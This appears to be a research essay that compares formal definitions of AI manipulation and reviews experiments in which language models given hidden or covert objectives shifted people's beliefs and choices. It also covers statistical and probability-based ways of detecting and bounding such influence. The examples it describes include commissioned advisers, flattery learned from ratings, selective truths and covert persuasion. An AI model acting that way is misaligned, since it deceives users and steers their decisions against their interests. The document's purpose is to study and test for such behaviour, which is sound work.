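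Unlike effects, which depend on the policy the AI has, incentives depend on which policies would score best. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the AI's decision has no rule until a policy supplies one. Choosing a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, in which we can measure effects.

An incentive to influence users can exist without affecting what they choose. Suppose a company gives its assistant a point whenever a user chooses plan B, and users follow its advice. The best policy always recommends B and earns 1 point per user. If users instead made the choice they would have made after a recommendation of A, that policy would earn 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the choice. But suppose training fails to produce that policy, and the assistant recommends the better plan whether or not it is rewarded for B. It earns 0.5 points per user on average,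 and the reward doesn't change what users choose. The incentive does require that some available message could change the choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them.

A hidden objective can also affect a user's choice without giving the assistant an incentive to influence it. In this model, plan A is better because plan B doesn't cover floods, but the brochure doesn't mention this. Among people who read only the brochure, 60% choose B, compared with 10% of those who learn about the exclusion. A neutral assistant mentions the exclusion. Another assistant has a hidden objective to save computing costs, and its score falls with every word it writes, so it only repeats the brochure. Nothing about the user affects either assistant's score, so neither has an incentive to influence the choice. But the hidden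 objective raises the share who choose B by 50 percentage points.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with a path-specific objective can still have effects of this kind. They relate this to a problem that Armstrong and Gorman identified, in which a variable that shares information with the agent's utility may change systematically even though the agent has no incentive to change it. They also compare their method with making people type a confirmation before they delete a computer file, which prevents accidents but not sabotage. Removing an incentive instead stops deliberate influence and relies on accidental influence being harmless.

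In the third model, the choice depends on the hidden objective even though the assistant uses only evidence. Plan A is cheaper and plan B covers more. The assistant can report only one fact, so it reports the price if its objective is to sell A and the coverage if its objective is to sell B. Users who hear the price choose A, and those who hear the coverage choose B. The distance between the two objectives is therefore 1, the maximum. But each message is one true and relevant fact, so the evidence-only condition holds.

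### Eight cases under five definitions

The table applies the definitions with all permitted influence set to zero. The relational column compares each assistant with a neutral one and exempts any objective the assistant has disclosed. The baseline is the user's choice with no AI, which for the adviser's users is an even guess between the two plans. The bits measure how much information the user's choice gives about the assistant's objective, with the fact and the person held fixed. Evidence means everything a message asserts. The incentive column shows whether the AI has an incentive to influence anything about the person.

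The flatterer learned to flatter from users' ratings and does so under every hidden objective. The urgent assistant changes its tone only when it is on commission. The open advocate announces that it works for one plan and then argues for that plan with facts. The case of unintended influence is an assistant that saves words. The defender corrects a propagandist's false claims. Neither the teacher nor the defender changes its behavior with the hidden objective, and both earn their scores when the person ends up with a true belief.

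| Case | Relational | Baseline | Bits | Evidence-only | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on commission | Excluded | Excluded only when B is better | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Flattery under every objective | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Selective truth | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Urgent framing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
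| Open advocacy | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Teacher | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Unintended influence | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Defence against another manipulator | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

When A is better, the baseline column allows the adviser on commission because half of its users choose B, just as they would by guessing. When B is better, all of them choose B, so the column excludes the adviser exactly when its advice is right. The column allows the assistant that saves words because its users choose B 60% of the time, as they would with only the brochure. It would exclude the neutral assistant because telling people about the floods changes their minds.

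The bit count excludes open advocacy because an announced objective still influences people. If half of the assistants say they work for A and half say they work for B, and users are partly persuaded, the users' choices carry information about which assistant they met. A tester can correct for this by counting bits only among assistants that make the same announcement. Apart from open advocacy, the column matches the relational one, as the theorem implies. The two would no longer match if the tester permitted a small amount of influence, because a commission that only one assistant in a thousand receives adds almost no bits to the count.

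The strangest result in the table is that the evidence-only condition excludes the teacher. The condition requires two messages with the same evidence to have the same effect. A clear proof and a muddled one can assert exactly the same things, but pupils will believe the clear one more often, so the condition treats clarity as influence that bypasses the evidence. Strictly, the advocate and the defender would fail for the same reason if they chose their words well. Of the three, the table excludes only the teacher because the teacher's skill lies largely in choosing words.

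The incentive definition allows only the assistant whose users lose out by accident. It excludes the teacher and the defender because both earn their scores by influencing what someone believes.

On these cases, the relational definition comes closest to ordinary judgement. It still allows the flattery, which most people would object to, and counts the word-saving assistant as manipulative, which some would dispute. But the cases are a small sample, and the definition matches ordinary judgement partly because everyone can agree on what a neutral assistant would say in them. People would disagree about that for a question such as how to vote.

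### Requiring independence and evidence together

A natural combination is to require both that the choice is independent of the hidden objective and that all influence passes through the evidence. This excludes everything that either definition excludes, including the flattery that the relational definition allows and the selective reviews that the evidence-only condition allows. Of the cases in the table, it allows only open advocacy and defence against another manipulator.

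Calling influence manipulative only if it both depends on a hidden objective and bypasses the evidence would instead let too much through. This definition would allow the teacher, but of the eight cases it would exclude only urgent framing. The adviser on commission and the selective reviews would pass because they work through evidence, and the flattery would pass because it is the same whatever the objective.

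A compromise might let the hidden objective influence the choice, but only through the evidence:

I(θ; C | X, q, h) = 0

Adding a limit on the objective's influence doesn't strengthen the evidence-only condition. The objective reaches the person only through the messages, so once the evidence X is fixed, the objective can't have more influence than the messages have. The evidence-only condition already sets the messages' influence to zero.

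Even the strict combination of the two definitions lets some cases through. Suppose a company trains all its assistants on insurers' brochures, and none of the assistants ever mentions that plan B excludes floods. This passes both tests, because the omission is the same whatever the hidden objective and every statement the assistants make is true. Yet 60% of users choose B, when only 10% would if they knew about the exclusion.

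The stricter reading of evidence might help. It defines evidence as what a reader would infer if they knew how the assistant decides what to say. Such a reader would know that the assistants never mention exclusions, so they would learn nothing from the silence. If ordinary users take the silence to mean that B has no exclusions, the stricter condition counts the difference as bypassing the evidence. But if users never think about exclusions, and would choose B just as often after a warning that the assistant doesn't report them, the stricter condition lets the omission through too.

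The strict reading lets through the prosecutor's investigation, which led the judge to convict 30 innocent defendants, because the judge knew how the investigation worked and drew the correct conclusion from every result. The relational definition exempts it because the prosecutor's aim is no secret. Withdrawing the exemption for disclosed objectives would exclude the prosecutor, but it would also exclude the open advocate, who declares an aim and chooses what to show. A definition that separates the two would need some measure of how much the person loses, such as the 30 wrongful convictions.

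The combination also excludes cases that it arguably shouldn't, such as a teacher's clear proof. To allow the proof, we could count a difference in wording only when it moves people away from what they would conclude if they fully understood the evidence. A clear proof moves pupils towards that conclusion, while flattery has no such tendency. But this change brings back the reflective baseline, and people may not reach any single conclusion on reflection. It would also permit flattery that happened to lead someone to the right plan.

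The word-saving assistant is a harder case because its users end up with worse plans, although its score doesn't depend on them. Anyone who thinks manipulation needs a motive could require an incentive as well as an effect. This might not miss much, because Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn. But the requirement would let developers pass without changing what happens to users. A recommender with a path-specific objective has no incentive to anger anyone, so it would pass even when the post that calm users prefer makes them just as angry as before.

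## Testing the definitions on people

The relational definition compares two executions of one person's conversation, but an experiment can observe only one of them. Experimenters address this by assigning the hidden objective at random, so that participants who get the neutral assistant and those who get the one on commission are alike on average in every other respect. The difference between the two groups' choices then estimates the objective's effect on the population they came from.

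### How many people a test needs

In the adviser example, 50% of users choose B with the neutral assistant and 75% with the one on commission. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 55 people in each group. The standard formula is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.85 reflects the chosen chance of detection and significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects are very expensive to find. Detecting 50% against 52% takes about 9,800 people per group.

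Some of the models that Williams and colleagues trained manipulated only two users in a hundred. Such a model could shift a group's choices by at most two percentage points. If a tester could recognise the vulnerable users in advance, and the model moved them from an even split to all choosing B, a dozen of them per group would be enough to detect the effect. But the tester would have to screen about 1,200 people to find those 24.

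It also helps to hold fixed which product is better. When A is better, 0% of people choose B under one objective and 50% under the other, and a dozen people per group is again enough to detect the difference. When B is better, everyone chooses B under both objectives, so no sample could show a difference. A company that tested its assistant only on questions where the sponsored product was the right answer would conclude that the commission was harmless.

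These figures are for detecting influence, but a definition that sets a limit requires evidence that influence is small. If an experiment with 55 people per group finds that half of each group chooses B, the true difference could still be as large as 19 points. Showing that the difference is below one point takes about 43,000 people per group, even if the true difference is zero, and the result covers only one choice and one fact.

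Even an unlimited sample would show only the effect on the group. The distance between two groups is never larger than the average distance for the people in them, and it may be smaller because opposite effects on different people can cancel. An experiment can therefore show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within the limit for every person.

### Hidden objectives against a neutral assistant

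The experiment closest to the adviser example involved 233 people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of them three hypothetical problems, either financial (such as choosing a product) or emotional (such as handling a conflict). Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. Each participant's agent either aimed to benefit them, had a hidden objective, or had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

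On the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-objective agent and 12.8% with the neutral agent. The financial figures are less certain because the paper's abstract reports 62.3% against 35.8% and its results section reports 61.4% against 28.3%. The gap is at least 26 points in both versions.

This comparison matches the relational definition, with the neutral agent as the reference. The researchers changed the agent's objective, kept the problems the same and knew which option was best. A reference is necessary because more than a quarter of financial decisions got worse even with the neutral agent, which was trying to help. A test that only compared people before and after the conversation would have attributed all of those worse decisions to the agent.

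Nobody observed the individual counterfactuals, but the two shares limit what they could have been. Leaving sampling error aside, the hidden objective caused a harmful shift in at least 29.5% of the emotional cases (the difference between the shares) and at most 42.3% (the share in which a harmful shift occurred). We can't tell which cases they were.

The psychological tactics added almost nothing to the rate of harmful shifts, but the experiment was too small to show that the two agents were equally effective, with about 39 people for each combination of agent and problem type. The tactics may have made people more suspicious of the agent. In the financial problems, 29% of people who interacted with the agent that had tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent that had only the objective. Most people in both groups still found their agent helpful.

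The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers screened out people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens to the people most at risk. The researchers also found weak evidence (p = 0.06) that participants became easier to influence as they worked through the emotional problems. If so, an experimenter can't recover an individual's counterfactual by giving the same person a neutral agent for one problem and a manipulative one for the next.

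A larger experiment in March 2026 studied more ordinary advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they believed a related statement, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. Some assistants had a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging spending. Others had a prosocial one, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives, and the rest had none.

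Assistants with harmful incentives moved people's beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction. Those with prosocial incentives didn't reliably move beliefs, perhaps because many people already agreed with the position the assistant was promoting. Across both kinds of incentive, the average shift was 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 for assistants without an incentive. That comparison matches the relational definition. However, the effect is small relative to the variation between people, so an experiment would need about 390 people per group to detect it reliably.

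The comparison between harmful and prosocial incentives is harder to interpret, because Shen and colleagues measured each shift in the direction of the assistant's own incentive. Without personalisation, the shifts were 9.7 points for harmful incentives and −2.8 for prosocial ones. If the two incentives pulled in opposite directions on the same statement, the −2.8 means that people moved 2.8 points towards the harmful side. The difference between the two executions would then be 6.9 points, not the 12.5 obtained by subtracting one reported shift from the other. Applying the relational definition requires measuring where people ended up on a common scale, rather than how well each assistant achieved its aim.

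We can't learn much about individuals from the average either. The standard deviation of the shifts was about 22 points both with and without an incentive. This could happen if the incentive moved everyone by the same amount, but it could also happen if individual effects had a standard deviation of up to 44 points, with some people moving far towards the assistant's aim and others far away from it.

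### Static cards as the baseline

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports the largest of these experiments: nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read a set of static cards, with no AI. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. In one condition, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the goal but no cues, and told it not to deceive.

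The table shows how many of the people who started out on the opposite side switched to the one being promoted.

| Topic | Static cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The comparison with cards matches the baseline definition, since it measures how far the AI moves people from where they would have ended up without it. But the baseline wasn't neutral, because the cards also favoured one side. The figures therefore show how much more persuasive the model was than one-sided information, and probably understate its influence compared with balanced information. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and this may partly explain why the model with only a covert goal did no better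 than those cards.

The two AI conditions had the same kind of goal but used different tactics, so comparing them comes closer to testing for influence that bypasses the evidence. The test is imperfect because nobody ensured that the two versions of the model gave people the same facts. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers asked for such cues and 8.8% when they didn't, yet the two versions changed people's minds at similar rates. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction. Together with the results of Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to estimate influence, although the cues did increase influence in the health conversations.

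A reanalysis of the same data could probably get closer to the relational definition. Some participants faced a model that promoted one option and others faced a model that promoted its rival, so the researchers could compare the two groups' final choices directly.

Participants could also act on their views with real bonus money. About 60% of those who discussed investments with the model put their bonus into the strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the policy studies, donations rose from 12.1% with cards to 14.6% with the covert goal, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 2,800 people per group, and the policy studies had about 1,200 because the researchers divided the 10,101 participants among three topics and three conditions.

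Results from one country didn't carry over reliably to others. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit money or sign up for something on policy and health topics, but the conversations strengthened their existing beliefs less often. A model that stayed within a limit in one country might therefore exceed it in another.

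### Whether disclosure removes the influence

The relational definition exempts objectives that the assistant has disclosed. The October 2026 test of DISARM, the interface that labels manipulative tactics, comes closest to checking whether that exemption is safe. Smith and colleagues found that beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's harmful objective without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them. The 3.3-point shift is a little over two standard errors above zero, so disclosure may not have removed all of the influence.

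Part of the 15.3 points may not be due to the agent. The researchers steered participants towards topics where their initial belief and confidence were lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise somewhat when people rate again. This affects both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the 12-point difference between them.

DISARM also took its labels from the agent's own plan, an advantage that a real product would lack. In that plan, the agent chose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply. When the researchers tried to infer the tactics from the conversations alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The experiment therefore shows what accurate disclosure can do, but not whether anyone could provide it for an uncooperative system.

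### What these experiments leave out

All four teams measured beliefs or choices soon after the conversation, so we don't know how long the changes would have lasted. Ethical rules make this hard to fix. Researchers who give an assistant a harmful objective have to tell participants the truth afterwards, which should undo the effect they would need to track. In the study comparing AI with debaters and canvassers, researchers could return to participants five to ten months later, when most of the AI's effect had faded, but they were studying persuasion rather than hidden objectives.

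The experiments also provide little evidence about assistants that adapt to one person over time. Shen and colleagues gave some assistants a profile of the user's personality, values and goals. The harmful shift was 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with personalisation adding as much as 5 points. A questionnaire before a single conversation is also a weak substitute for the months of history a companion app could draw on.

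The largest gap in these experiments is that the researchers always wrote the hidden objective into the model's instructions. This made the objective easy to assign at random, but an instructed model may behave differently from one that learned its objective in training. The first version of the DISARM agent was so obvious that participants recognised its intent without help, and the researchers had to make it subtler. A model that learned manipulation from user feedback would have kept whatever tactics users failed to notice.

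A developer could test trained objectives by randomly assigning people to models trained with different rewards, for example with and without users' ratings. It would need several models for each reward, because even models trained with the same reward differ.

### Replacing the people

Experiments on people are slow and need large samples, so some researchers simulate the person instead. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models advise a user played by GPT-4o in 1,000 scenarios. They found that the tactics of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, were highly sensitive to both harmful and benign changes in its instructions. This test applies the relational comparison to messages. The comparison is easy to repeat with a simulated user because the tester can erase the user's memory and start again.

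It is doubtful that simulated users respond as people do. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between how manipulative a model was and how well the simulated user resisted it. But GPT-4o played the user and a version of GPT-4o also scored the conversations, so part of that correlation may reflect how GPT-4o models manipulation. When Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods of rating manipulation and persuasion to the conversations with real people in their study, only one rating correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs had changed, at 0.14.

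The Google DeepMind team found that when a language model played the participant in policy conversations, 64.5% of Gemini's replies under explicit instructions contained manipulative cues, about twice the share with real people. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and synthetic participants interact.

Predicting real people's beliefs from transcripts works somewhat better. Shen and colleagues gave four language models each conversation and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual ones at between 0.38 and 0.46, so even the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. GPT-4o underestimated the average change, predicting 2.0 points when the actual figure was 3.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it, predicting 5.5 and 6.1. The paper's abstract, however,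 describes the models as systematically underestimating the shifts.

### Bounding the messages instead

A limit on how much the messages depend on the objective avoids the need to predict anyone's beliefs. Suppose that, whatever the person has typed so far, the distributions of the assistant's next message under two objectives are within total variation distance δ of each other. The limit on the person's beliefs then follows in four steps:

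1. Run the two executions side by side with the same person. Total variation distance guarantees that we can match the random draws so that both assistants send an identical message with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. As long as the messages are identical, the person has seen the same things in both executions and replies in the same way, whether they are gullible, suspicious or distracted.
3. After T messages, the two conversations are still identical with probability at least 1 − Tδ.
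4. The distributions of the person's final beliefs can therefore differ by at most Tδ.

With ten messages and a δ of 0.001, the objective can change the probability of any belief or choice by at most one percentage point. This bound is the data-processing inequality, stated in terms of distance and extended to conversations in which the person replies. It also covers lasting change, provided the assistant has no other contact with the person, because whatever they believe a year later still depends on the objective only through the conversation.

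A tester can estimate this distance much more directly than the effect on beliefs. Language models write one word piece at a time (a word or part of one) and assign a probability to every possible next piece. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a given message was under each objective. If P_θ(m) is the probability of message m under objective θ, then

TV(P_θ, P_θ′) = average of max(0, 1 − P_θ′(m) / P_θ(m))

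where the average is over messages sent under θ. Suppose plan A is better and θ is the commission. Half the messages recommend A, which the neutral assistant is more likely to send, so they contribute 0. The other half recommend B, which the neutral assistant never sends, so they contribute 1. The average is 0.5, the distance in the adviser's table.

The method also works on whole conversations with real people. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's messages and of the person's replies. The replies depend only on what the person has seen, so their probabilities are the same under both objectives and cancel in the ratio. A tester could use an experiment's logs to calculate how likely the assistant's side of each conversation would have been under another objective, then average the results. Opposite effects on different people wouldn't offset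 each other, because the tester would measure the distance for each person before averaging. With 1,000 conversations, the estimate would be within about 0.04 of the true value 95% of the time. None of the researchers above did this, although the method requires only standard facts about probability.

The estimate would often be too high to be useful, because it counts every change in wording. Suppose an objective typically raises or lowers the probability of each word piece by 10%, without changing the advice. Over a conversation of 2,000 pieces, the distance would be about 0.97, which permits almost any change in the person's beliefs.

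A company could reduce this problem by restricting what the user sees. If the assistant could send only a recommendation of A or B and up to three facts from a fixed list of ten, there would be 352 possible messages. A tester could then calculate the probability of each one under both objectives. The user would lose most of what makes a conversation helpful, as with the oracle that could choose only from a short list of answers.

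Tests on particular features of messages have the opposite weakness, since they can only show that the distance is at least a certain size. In Google DeepMind's synthetic conversations, 22.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model had a covert goal, compared with 1.9% when its task was to help the participant decide. The two distributions of replies are therefore at least 0.2 apart. The language model that identified the cues matched human raters in only 57% of difficult cases, but its errors don't affect this conclusion as long as it wasn't told which objective produced each reply, because it could then flag one set more often only if the replies differed.

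All these calculations are estimates from conversations a tester has seen. A proof would have to cover every conversation a user might have, and checking them one by one is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten pieces. The proof would also have to show that the AI can influence the person only through the messages.

The easiest way to meet these conditions is to keep the objective away from the model. If the software that writes the advice never receives any information about the commission, its messages can't depend on it, and δ is 0. Proving this requires inspecting what the software receives, but not analyzing the neural network. However, this approach protects the user only from objectives that arrive as an input.

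To guard against an objective that the deployed model might have learned in training, a company could run a reference copy alongside it and limit how far the two can differ. If no word piece is more than e^ε times as probable under one as under the other, the distance between them over a conversation of n pieces is at most ε√n/2. Keeping that distance below 0.01 over 2,000 pieces would require an ε of about 0.00045. The deployed model would then be almost identical to the reference copy, so the company might as well deploy the copy. The limit also helps only if the copy has not learned the same objective.

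It isn't clear that anyone has a proof of this kind for a conversational model that people use. The experiments above show that instructing a model to pursue an objective can change people's choices, and withholding the instruction would prevent that. A proof about an objective learned in training would need a comparison model known not to have that objective, and these experiments didn't have one.
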